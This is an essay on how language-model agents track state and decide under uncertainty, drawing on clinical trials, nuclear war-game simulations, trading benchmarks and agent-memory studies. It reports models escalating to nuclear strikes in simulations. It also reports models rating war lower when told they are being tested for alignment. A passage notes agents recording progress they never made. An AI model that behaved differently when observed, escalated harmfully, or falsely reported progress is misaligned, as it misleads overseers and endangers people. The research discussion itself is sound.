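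In the two-action game described earlier, writing a belief into the prompt produced no consistent gain. GraphDx's results may differ because it also gives the model a ranked list of actions, which leaves the model less to work out.

### Models working beside clinicians

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that measured patient outcomes in 16 primary care facilities in Kenya. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use an electronic record system with or without help from a language model. The model could only assist the officers. Patients' true conditions could not be observed directly, and a wrong treatment could do lasting harm.

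Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the model's help, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. An independent review of adverse events found no sign of a safety problem. This is reassuring about models as advisers, but it is little evidence about models that act alone, because clinicians in the trial could reject bad advice.

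Models have done well at diagnosing past cases. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, DeepSeek-V3 reached 90.0% accuracy on 154 real emergency patients, compared with 77.5% for junior emergency physicians. The study was retrospective, so the answers did not affect anyone's care.

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and found more uneven performance. The models were better at final diagnosis and management than at differential diagnosis, listing the diseases that could explain the findings so far. A differential diagnosis is the clinical counterpart of a belief, and a sequential decision depends on it from the first step.

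### Simulated nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as national decision-makers in simulated conflicts. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated, although peaceful actions were more common. Most of the models produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. The 2026 paper also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar risks in 12 newer models, including some designed for longer reasoning.

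Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two players led rival nuclear states for up to 40 turns. On every turn, each player announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither player saw the other's choice until both had moved. No person or program reviewed an action before it took effect, and the players could not take it back. They saw only descriptions of the actions, not the values Payne assigned them, which ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, with a limited nuclear strike at 450.

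At least one side reached level 450 or higher in 95% of the games, and level 850 or higher in 76%. The 95% figure may overstate the rate of tactical nuclear use, which is how it is usually reported, because it would also count a game that jumped straight to level 850 or 950, both of which are threats of strategic attack. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the alarming headlines that experiments like this have produced.

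Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put the rate of tactical use at about 75%. The gap may come from counting players instead of games. Payne's figures for each model imply that 32 of the 42 players (76%) crossed the 450 line.

No player chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest action they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all actions. Deadlines also seemed to matter, as GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, Payne used different scenarios for games with and without deadlines, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

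Those stories are the main reason for caution. In one deadline scenario, the players were told that an enemy nuclear attack was imminent, that whoever hesitated faced annihilation, and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". The scoring also rewarded escalation. Territory moved towards the side that escalated further, roughly in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The players could see the results of earlier turns, so some of their escalation may have been good play under these rules.

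The scoring is a weaker explanation for the lack of concessions. A symbolic concession was worth −5, barely below the 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, so a player making one should have given up almost no extra territory. But several scenarios included warnings that backing down or appearing weak would bring disaster, and the players may have been responding to those.

Payne also built in accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three levels higher. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes this mechanism.

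The objection is sound if someone treats the three wars as a forecast, because their number depends on a probability Payne picked. But the accidents do illustrate a problem for designers, since a limit set just below the worst outcome leaves no margin for errors in carrying out an action.

Other simulations have begun more calmly. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) report that they expected escalation after reading the earlier studies. In their first game, AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war for several turns. League and Dawson then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

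A scenario can also make models look safer than they are. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each of the 32 scenarios gave the likely success, public support, casualties and cost, and called for a single judgement rather than a sequence of decisions. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

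The sentence also changed what influenced the ratings. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 with it. Evaluators would rarely tell a model so bluntly that it is being tested, but the result means they can't assume it will behave the same way in use. Chupilkin recommends comparing answers with and without an obvious sign of testing.

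These simulations show that models can escalate to extremes without being ordered to. They do not establish how often models would do so in a real crisis.

### Trading with real prices

In trading, the hidden facts include future prices and other traders' intentions. A model can't undo a purchase, because it can sell only at the new price. *StockBench* (2025) gives agents prices, company data and news headlines each day, and scores their profits and control of risk. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) has models manage a portfolio of several assets using live market data. It found that high scores on conventional model tests did not necessarily mean good performance in markets.

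These trials are far too short to separate skill from luck. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a live trial that had been running for two months and an earlier one that lasted 24 days.

Suppose a skilled model beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with random variation of 15 points (one standard deviation). Over T years, its expected lead is 5T points and the random variation is 15√T points. Over two months, the expected lead is 0.8 points and the random variation is 6.1. If results follow a normal distribution, the skilled model finishes those two months ahead of the market about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a model with no skill. It would take 36 years for the expected lead to reach twice the random variation.

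Comparing many models makes luck more misleading. If 20 models with no skill traded independently for two months, the best would finish about 11 points ahead of the market on average. Someone who saw only the winner could mistake that lead for skill. Replaying old prices allows a longer test, but a model may have learned from its training data what happened next.

A short trial can also miss the losses that matter most. A trading strategy might gain 1% in most months but have a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. It would show a profit in 96% of two-month trials, even though it loses money on average. The same problem affects any system whose worst errors are rare.

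### How far the results from games carry over

Researchers can measure a model's mistakes precisely in a game because they know the hidden facts, the payoffs and often the best move. They rarely know any of these in a clinic or a crisis, and how this affects measurement depends on the type of failure.

Losing track of recorded facts probably carries over most directly, because adding up doses on a chart is much like following tiles on a board. Real records also contain more distractions. Tan and colleagues found that models could be misled by irrelevant details in a patient's history, such as an old fracture.

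Inference is likely to be worse outside games. A game's rules usually supply a complete list of hidden states and their probabilities, but a hospital ward has neither. A program that took over the calculation would need the same missing information. GraphDx gets its disease and symptom weights from a language model, so that model's errors can affect the program's scores.

When a model has a good estimate but acts on it badly, the error is harder to detect in a clinic because there is no agreed table of payoffs. Doctors may disagree, for example, about how many unnecessary scans are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer.

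Old records can't settle the matter either, because they show only what happened after the choices staff made. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) uses the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain and warns that these records can't simulate the effects of other testing decisions. A model that requests a test with no recorded result is charged for it but gets no information. In the Microsoft benchmark, another model invents the missing results, so the score for an unusual but sensible approach depends partly on invented data.

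Poor planning is also harder to detect, because the harm may be delayed or rare. A researcher can quickly replay a game a thousand times. But the trial in Kenya, with more than 9,000 patients, was too small to settle whether the model helped, and its main measure covered only the first 14 days.

Medical decisions can be easier for a language model than games in some ways. Models have learned much about medicine from text, which helps them recognise diseases, but they have little to recall when they play a newly invented game. Clinicians can also ask another question, repeat a test or correct many mistakes before those mistakes cause harm. A model that plays poker badly may therefore still be good at diagnosis. But accuracy in diagnosis doesn't show that the model will order tests sensibly or stop before an irreversible mistake.

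For a narrow task, a builder can recreate some of the advantages of a game. On the paracetamol ward, the builder could take charts that staff have confirmed are complete, delete one dose from some of them, and check whether the model asks about the gap or orders another tablet. The builder would know the right answer in every case. The deletions would need to match how doses go missing from real charts, for instance when a patient moves from the emergency department to the ward. If the deletions were random, the model might pass the test and still fail to notice that the 09:00 dose is missing from the chart.

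## Keeping the state of the case outside the conversation

Losing track of recorded facts is the easiest of these failures to prevent outside the model, because ordinary software can store doses and add them up without error. The state record, which is the structured store in the paracetamol example, does this. The model reads the record and may propose changes to it, but doesn't need to remember what it wrote three hours ago.

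Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, measured how much it helps to keep the state of the case outside the conversation. Their test logs list events that grant, withdraw or restore a computer service's permission to write to a database, mixed with routine lines that change nothing. The model must decide whether one service may write now. Each log is paired with another that has the opposite answer because the order or one detail of the deciding events differs, so guessing scores about 50%.

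Qwen2.5-14B scored 83% after 8 events and 48% after 256 when it read the whole log. It scored 85% at 256 events when it read only the current facts, which a program had extracted from the log. Its score fell to 67% when the prompt contained both. A builder who includes the full log with the current facts as a precaution may therefore lose much of the benefit.

With stronger models, the problem appears only in longer logs. The largest reader in the study, gpt-oss-120b, scored 95% on logs of 256 events. At 1,024 events, it scored 87% from the log and 99% from the record, which used about a twentieth as many tokens. A strong model could probably read a patient's chart directly if it listed only eight doses. The record would still be useful, because a program that checks the model's proposals needs data it can calculate with.

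### Building the record

1. Choose the variables. Start from the decisions the system must make and list every fact that could change one of them. Guo and Guo give an exact test: two case histories may share the same record only if no later event and no later question could call for different answers. On the ward, "had paracetamol today" fails this test, because a dose at 08:00 and a dose at 16:00 lead to different earliest times for the next one.
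2. Give each variable a type. A dose is a number of milligrams with a date and time. Liver condition is one of "normal", "impaired" and "unknown". Every type needs "unknown" as a permitted value, because a blank field can look like a "no".
3. Attach a source, a time and a confidence to each value. Two times are useful: when the event happened and when someone entered it. The source matters even if nobody ever asks about it. In Guo and Guo's logs, a withdrawal by the security office outranks a later grant by the operations desk, so a system that stored only "denied" could not tell whether the new grant should count. A pharmacist's confirmation and a drowsy patient's recollection need the same distinction.
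4. Define the operations that may change the record. The ward needs four: add a dose, correct a dose, open a question and close a question. Each has a list of who may use it and what evidence it requires, and none deletes anything. In *ESAA* (2026), a design for agents that write software, the model never writes to the state. It submits intentions, and a conventional program validates and applies them.
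5. Rebuild the prompt from the record at every step. *L3M* (2026) computes everything the model sees from stored records, so the same records always produce the same view, and only one process can add to them. On the ward, a miscount in the model's last reply would disappear at the next step unless some operation had entered it in the record.

The model can still help fill the record if its task is small. Shown one log line at a time, Qwen2.5-14B turned 35,743 of 35,744 lines into correct structured updates. At 256 events, it scored 80% when a program applied those updates and the model read the result, 59% when the model applied the same updates to the table itself, and 50% when it kept its own written ledger, revising it every 16 events. The model dropped ledger entries it treated as inactive, and only 8 of 80 final ledgers still mentioned the service in question. Lack of space did not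 cause this, since the final ledgers used 171 of the 256 tokens available.

The program needs a complete rule for each operation. Guo and Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 their written policy and update format and asked it to write the code. Its program disagreed with the reference on 257 of 2,000 new histories, all because the format did not specify whether "reconfirming" a withdrawn permission restores it. After they settled that point, the program agreed on all 2,000. Similarly, if a nurse on a ward enters "refused" at 16:00 and "given" at 16:20, the designer must decide in advance whether the entries describe one dose or a conflict for someone to resolve.

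### When the model ignores the record

A model can act wrongly even when its record of the case is correct. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave models simulated projects in which a user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and mentions finished ones again. The model had to carry out each step exactly once unless the user clearly ordered a repeat. The table shows the share of ten-step projects that Qwen3-235B completed without a mistake.

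| What the model received | Without reasoning at each turn | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An exact checklist as well | 55% | 80% |
| A one-line instruction derived from the state | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, plus a program that refused wrong steps | 98% | 95% |

In one case the model acknowledged that a step was marked as done on the checklist, then did it again. Schepanowski and Ling saw something similar in the 8-puzzle, where providing a correct board and a list of legal moves did not lead to solutions.

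A ledger that the model kept itself raised the success rate to 70%, more than the exact checklist did. This seems to contradict Guo and Guo, but the two ledgers worked differently. In the project test, the model added short status lines, a program displayed them at every turn, and the conversation remained available. In the permission test, the model rewrote the whole ledger and could permanently lose entries. Writing things down may help a model attend to them, but a program should keep the only official copy.

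### Event log, snapshot or both

A snapshot stores only the current values. It is small and quick to read, but each change overwrites the previous value. An event log stores every change in order and never alters an old entry, and a program calculates the current values by replaying the log. Suppose a nurse discovers at 18:00 that the 10:00 dose was 500 mg instead of 1,000 mg. With a log, the nurse adds a correction and the program recalculates. A snapshot that held only "24-hour total: 4,000 mg" would have no entry for the 10:00 dose to correct, and nobody could establish later what information the system had when it approved the 16:00 dose.

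In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the log is the only authoritative record, and the working state is always recalculated from it. The log also stores the replies of models and tools, so an investigator can replay a run exactly without calling a model again. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a system that overwrites a few settings, such as the agent's status, and keeps a permanent log of everything else. Saving an event took less than a millisecond and recovering from a crash took less than 20 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to do without a log.

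High-stakes systems should usually keep both a log and a snapshot, with the log as the authority and the snapshot derived from it. Given how Qwen scored when it saw both, the model should receive the snapshot, along with a way to look up the log entries behind a value. *FlowState* (2026) points out that old evidence left out of a compact state can become relevant again when the focus changes.

### A ward record with one open question

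Suppose another patient arrived in the emergency department at 18:00 on Monday and moved to the ward at 21:00. At 17:00 on Tuesday, the snapshot looks like this.

| Entry | Value | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 1,000 mg, Monday 22:00 | ward nurse | confirmed |
| Dose | 1,000 mg, Tuesday 04:00 | ward nurse | confirmed |
| Dose | 1,000 mg, Tuesday 10:00 | ward nurse | confirmed |
| Dose | 1,000 mg, Tuesday 16:00 | ward nurse | confirmed |
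| Emergency department dose | 0 or 1,000 mg, Monday 18:00 to 21:00 | no chart received | open, 20% given |

The confirmed doses come to 4,000 mg, so the patient can have no more until 22:00. If the emergency department also gave a dose, the patient had already received 5,000 mg in 24 hours by 16:00. The emergency department's dose will have left the 24-hour window by 22:00, so the rule on totals will not block the next tablet. But the open entry still affects whether a doctor should examine the patient before anyone gives more.

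The possible dose needs its own entry, because a program that added 20% of 1,000 mg to the total would get 4,200 mg, an amount this patient cannot have had.

When new evidence arrives, a program revises the belief. For a POMDP, the full formula is:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

Here b is the old belief, a is the action, o is the observation that followed and b′ is the new belief. The sum predicts how the action may have changed the state. The factor O gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Asking a question cannot change what happened on Monday, so in this case the sum equals the old belief and the formula becomes Bayes' rule.

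Suppose the nurse asks, and the patient denies having had a tablet in the emergency department. A patient who had one would deny it with probability 0.3, having forgotten or not known what the tablet was. A patient who had none would deny it with probability 0.9. The new belief is:

P(given | denial) = (0.20 × 0.3) / (0.20 × 0.3 + 0.80 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 0.077

The denial lowers the probability from 20% to about 8%. The size of the drop depends on the estimate of 0.3. If the patient arrived confused, and 80% of such patients would deny a dose they had received, the probability falls only to 18%. A hospital could estimate these figures by comparing past patients' answers with complete emergency charts.

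The record should store the denial itself, and the program should calculate the 7.7% from it. If the record held only the latest probability, a second nurse who entered the same denial would lower the belief to 2.7% with no new evidence. The result of the calculation must also affect something outside the model's text, because models given a belief in the prompt did not consistently make better choices.

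### Committing to a result before acting

The ward's designer can list the variables in advance. For open-ended work on websites or command lines, Jeong and colleagues propose that the model create the state as it goes along. In their State-Centric Decision Process, published in May 2026, the model describes how the world should look after its next action, in a form that someone could check. It then acts, and the system compares the result with the description. There are four operations:

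1. Propose writes a chain of such conditions from the present state to the goal, for example "the return flight costs less than the remaining budget".
2. Realize chooses an action that should make the next condition true.
3. Validate reads the result and counts how many of the next conditions it satisfies. These become certified states. One action can satisfy several at once.
4. Replan writes a new chain if repeated attempts at the same condition fail.

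Only Validate reads the environment's raw output. Propose and Realize work from certified states, so a misleading web page can't directly influence the next action.

On all five benchmarks, the method had the best overall result among systems without extra training. On TravelPlanner, which asks for trips that meet a budget and other constraints, it produced a fully valid plan in 65.6% of cases, compared with 44.4% for the best rival. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, it scored 31.8% to the best rival's 28.3%, though another system did slightly better on the hardest tasks. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require linking several facts, it gave the exact answer 58.3% and 41.4% of the time, compared with 54.2% and 34.2% for the best rivals.

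Many of the rival methods were run with the language models from their original publications, so some of these margins may reflect a difference in models. On TravelPlanner, the system also used ordinary software to show the model only options that already met the constraints, and this filtering probably explains much of the lead. ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, gives the fairest comparison because every method used GPT-4. The new method scored 59.2 there, compared with 47.9 for the best rival, and the gap grew from about 11 points overall to almost 16 on long tasks.

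Jeong and colleagues also estimated what each part contributes:

| Benchmark | Full system | Without Validate | Without Replan | One condition per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 96.7 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 96.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 59.2 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 32.0 |
| AssistantBench | 31.8 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 21.3 |
| HotpotQA | 67.2 | 16.2 | 49.6 | 62.8 |
| MuSiQue | 51.9 | 10.1 | 36.6 | 49.1 |

These scores were rescaled with factors from the recorded runs, so the order of importance is more reliable than the exact sizes. TravelPlanner and the two question sets also use a different measure here from the success rates above. Checking the result matters most on every benchmark except TravelPlanner, where the filter had already removed the bad options.

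But Validate is also a language model. Its verdict that the goal had been reached matched the correctness of the final answer 79% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue. A state "certified" this way is too unreliable a basis for releasing a drug. The retry rule is also dangerous for irreversible actions. If a nurse gives the tablet but the chart updates late, Validate finds no dose and Realize tries again. A ward system would have to check whether the first attempt took effect before allowing another.

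### Two harnesses and one model

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a harness can change a result. In September 2026, ARC Prize used two harnesses to run Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to compress long conversations.

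| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run on the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run on the Standard harness. Astra scored higher on the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize reports single runs instead of averages, so chance may explain why "none" beat "low" on the Standard harness, but it is very unlikely to explain the adapter's lead of more than 35 points at every effort level.

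A score measures a model and its surrounding system together, so a builder who changes the system has to test again. It is also easy to compare scores from different systems by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played on the Standard harness.

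The gap does not measure the value of memory alone, because the adapter changes at least two things at once. The same problem affects an earlier comparison, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness then in use discarded private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, but OpenAI gives no score for either change alone. OpenAI also trains its models with these features, so part of the gain may come from matching the training conditions.

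The results also don't show that a structured record would work as well. The adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read, so no nurse or program could find a wrong dose in it. The visible notes are closer to a state record. In one game, Astra wrote down the turn number and its coordinates, and noted that it was facing west and carrying nothing.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), which had a model carry out a long checksum calculation through tool calls, concludes that a model can hold exact state if the system manages its context, keeps its reasoning and uses voting to make the arithmetic reliable. This supports letting the model keep its own state, which may be enough for a game, but a hospital also needs a record that someone other than the model can inspect and correct.

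### When the record itself is wrong

A wrong entry does more damage in a record than in a conversation, because every later step relies on it being true. Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the state used by their refusing program. Success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 wrong entries per project, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5. Wrong entries usually show up as conflicts with independent evidence, such as a tablet count that doesn't match the charted doses or staff repeatedly overriding the same refusal. The remedy is to check for such conflicts routinely, show the source beside every value, and correct errors with a new log entry that triggers a recalculation.

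Stale data are harder to notice because each value was once right. If the latest dose on the chart was at 10:00 and it is now 17:00, either the patient missed the 16:00 dose or the chart is behind. The warning sign is an entry older than the normal interval between updates. Each type of value should have an expiry time, after which the program changes the value to "unknown" instead of repeating it. The system should read the source again before an irreversible action.

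Designers can spot a missing variable when two patients have identical records but experienced staff treat them differently. For example, a record that lists only doses of plain paracetamol would look complete for a patient who also takes co-codamol, which contains paracetamol. The best place to look is the reasons staff give for overrides, because they tend to name the fact that the record lacks. The designer can then add the variable and rebuild old cases from the log, if the log kept the original prescriptions. Until then, any entry in a free-text field for other relevant facts should send the case to a person.

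Finally, a model may write its own guesses into the record. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) warns that agents that maintain their own state sometimes record progress they never made. Requiring a complete answer can make this worse. Jeong and colleagues found that a model pressed to fill every gap supplied plausible values without evidence, and that partial findings marked as uncertain worked better. An entry is suspicious if it has no source or if its only source is the model.

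The remedy is to separate proposing a change from committing it. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the program counted a step as done only when it received a valid receipt from the action, and a written claim of success had no effect. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a system that audits requirements, files and facts before treating them as progress. On the ward, the program would add a dose only after a nurse scanned the tablet and the patient's wristband. If the model inferred that the emergency department had probably given a dose, the program would record that as an open question, with the evidence attached, and leave the confirmed total unchanged.

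## Choosing whether to act, ask or wait

When the state record contains an open question, the system can act on the information it has, ask someone or wait. In a ReAct loop, the model makes this choice in its generated text, so nobody can check which risks affected the choice. A program can make the choice instead if it has a probability for each possible state, a table of losses and a rule for combining them. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this approach to an email assistant that decided when to help schedule a meeting.

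### A loss table for one tablet

The patient in the earlier example is in pain at 01:00, with three charted doses and a possible fourth at 09:00 the previous morning. If the patient denies having had that dose, its probability falls from 20% to 7.7%. The nurse can then give 1,000 mg now, withhold it until 09:00, when the possible dose leaves the 24-hour window, or telephone the emergency department. We assume for now that the call always reveals whether the patient had the dose.

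| Action | Loss if the patient had the 09:00 dose | Loss if not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 100 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Withhold | 0 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The losses are invented, and only their ratios matter. Each loss is the harm beyond what the best possible action in that state would have caused. Withholding therefore has a loss of 0 if the patient received the earlier dose, because the pain continues but no permitted dose could have relieved it.

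The expected loss of an action a is Σ b(s)ℓ(a, s), where b(s) is the probability of state s and ℓ(a, s) is the loss from taking action a in that state. The expected loss is 0.077 × 100 = 7.7 for giving and 0.923 × 5 = 4.6 for withholding. Asking has a loss of 1 in either state, so it is the best choice.

Let p be the probability of the uncharted dose. Asking is better than giving the tablet when 1 < 100p, or p > 0.01, and better than withholding it when 1 < 5(1 − p), or p < 0.80. Below 1%, the risk is too small to justify a call, and above 80%, the answer would too rarely change the decision to withhold. If nobody answers the phone, the nurse should give the tablet only when 100p < 5(1 − p), or p is below about 4.8%.

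The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve the decision, before subtracting the cost of getting it. Here the best choice has an expected loss of 4.6 without the call and a loss of 0 after it, so the value is 4.6. Subtracting the cost of the call leaves 3.6. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the system is.

### When the answer can be wrong

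Suppose the emergency department's answer is wrong 10% of the time, whichever answer is true. The expected loss from asking and following the answer becomes:

1 + 0.1 × 100p + 0.1 × 5(1 − p) = 1.5 + 9.5p

At 7.7% this comes to 2.2, still less than half the loss from withholding. But asking is now best only between about 1.7% and 24%. At 7.7%, the call stops being worthwhile once more than about 29% of answers are wrong.

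Errors may also depend on the hidden fact. If staff never charted the 09:00 dose, a clerk who reads the emergency chart over the telephone will answer "none" whether or not the patient had it. A nurse who trusts this answer will always give the tablet, with an expected loss of 8.7 (1 + 7.7), which is worse than withholding the tablet without asking. The nurse should instead speak to whoever was on duty that morning.

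### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines a similar problem in economics, which is whether to develop wilderness that can't be restored afterward. If the owner may learn more about the land's value, preserving it has extra value because the owner can still use the new information to decide whether to develop it. A calculation based only on present knowledge misses this extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. It exists even for an owner who has no dislike of risk.

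Suppose the emergency department's complete charts arrive electronically at 02:00 and tell the nurse what to do. If the loss of 5 for untreated pain is spread evenly over the eight hours until 09:00, each hour adds about 0.6. Waiting until 02:00 has an expected loss of 0.58, because the delay causes a loss only if the patient could have had the tablet. The chance to learn from the charts lowers the expected loss by about 4.0 compared with a plan to withhold the tablet all night. Waiting also has a lower expected loss than calling immediately.

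The result changes if the charts may be late. Let q be the probability that they arrive by 02:00, and suppose the nurse telephones if they don't. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.58 + (1 − q), which is less than 1 only if q is above 58%. If no charts are coming, the nurse makes the same call an hour later and the patient has an extra hour of pain. So waiting is worthwhile only if someone will learn something meanwhile or the situation will improve, as it does at 09:00. Each decision to wait should include the information expected, a deadline and what to do if nothing arrives.

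Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A patient with sepsis may deteriorate beyond recovery while a doctor waits for test results, so the table needs a loss for delay as well as for the wrong treatment.

### Taking the choice out of the text

*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) separates three jobs that a single model call usually combines. One component estimates quantities such as the probability that the system has enough information. A fixed rule uses these estimates to choose an action, and another component carries it out, for example by writing a question. The estimates may come from a language model, but the rule always chooses the same action for the same inputs.

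Sun tested this with a small IBM model that had to schedule meetings from incomplete requests. Each meeting needed a date, start time, duration and list of attendees. When a single model call both chose what to do and did it, the model succeeded every time with one detail missing, but only 60% of the time with three missing and 10% with four. When a separate rule made the choice, it succeeded every time. These results come from ten runs per scenario, and the rule-based system asked for all the missing details in one question, which helped it stay within the six-turn limit.

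A search task gives more direct evidence about this choice. The model had to decide whether to answer a question from the passages it had retrieved or retrieve more. On 50 questions that needed another search, it succeeded in about 12% of cases when it chose for itself, and in 86% when it only estimated whether the passages were sufficient and a threshold on that estimate determined whether to search. In 64% of its failures, the model wrote that the answer was missing from the passages and stopped anyway. But on questions that needed no further search, the system ran an average of 0.62 extra searches with the threshold, compared with 0.10 when the model chose for itself.

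Separation also made errors easier to repair. When Sun repeated the meeting test with Llama 3 8B, the system succeeded in only 75% of runs with one detail missing. It had correctly found that the duration was missing and decided to ask, but then asked for the start time. Restricting questions to the missing details raised success to 100% without changing the estimate or the rule.

### Training a model to use the losses

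A general assistant may have no fixed loss table because users describe the stakes in their own words. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to handle such descriptions. Every case had two options and two possible errors. If the loss is c₁ for acting unnecessarily and c₂ for failing to act when needed, the system should act when the probability of the event is at least c₁/(c₁ + c₂). For instance, if the loss is 100 for supporting a student unnecessarily and 1,000 for missing a dropout, the system should offer support when the probability of dropping out is at least 9.1%.

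The researchers first asked each model for a probability without mentioning the stakes, then presented the same evidence with the stakes and asked for a probability and a decision. Before training, when the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. The probability also changed between the two prompts by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain, although the evidence was the same.

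The researchers trained each model on its original probabilities, each paired with the action that the formula recommends for it. This taught the models to keep the probability fixed as the costs changed, but didn't give them better probabilities. In models trained to answer directly, the unexplained movement fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Models trained to write out the calculation usually made the most consistent decisions, but some did worse than before training when the costs came in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet instead of an insurance policy.

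In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs in half of the prompts with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one stating how long an intervention takes. When untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. When the prompt included both costs, the trained models still chose the wrong action for their stated belief in 12% to 27% of cases.

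The researchers therefore combined two trained models. The first looked for missing loss figures and stopped if it found any. Otherwise, it passed the case to the second, which made the decision. This routed system was right from start to finish in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six models. A decision counted as right if it was consistent with the system's own belief, so a system that wrongly put a risk at 2% and acted accordingly would still pass. When the losses are already in a table, as on the ward, a program can find an empty cell and compare two numbers without this training.

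### When to stop asking

One answer may still leave enough doubt for another question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the calculation for the telephone call into a stopping rule:

1. The model proposes a few questions with a limited set of answers.
2. It estimates how likely each answer is and how each would change its belief.
3. The system calculates the expected value of the best action before and after each question, and subtracts the cost of asking.
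4. It asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, so the same doubt could justify more questions about a patient. But the rule looks only one question ahead. It would give no value to asking "Who was on duty this morning?", because the name alone would not change the decision, even though the person named knows about the tablet.

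*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to recognise when to stop asking questions. The researchers started with simulated medical conversations in which the last answer sharply increased the chance of a correct diagnosis, then made a copy of each with a less useful final question and answer. The model learned to stop after the original and continue after the altered copy, with a written reason for each decision. A model trained on ordinary examples had learned to stop when a conversation was long, but the paired conversations were the same length, so length could not tell the model which decision was right.

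CaRT produced more correct diagnoses than asking a fixed number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were absent from the training data, but the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples both did worse on these than asking a fixed number of questions. The written reasons had mixed effects. In a test on 102 conversations, CaRT made the right choice 66% of the time, while a version trained without reasons did so 85% of the time. CaRT learns when a diagnosis is likely to be correct, but not how much harm a wrong one would do, so a hospital would still need a loss table to account for that harm.

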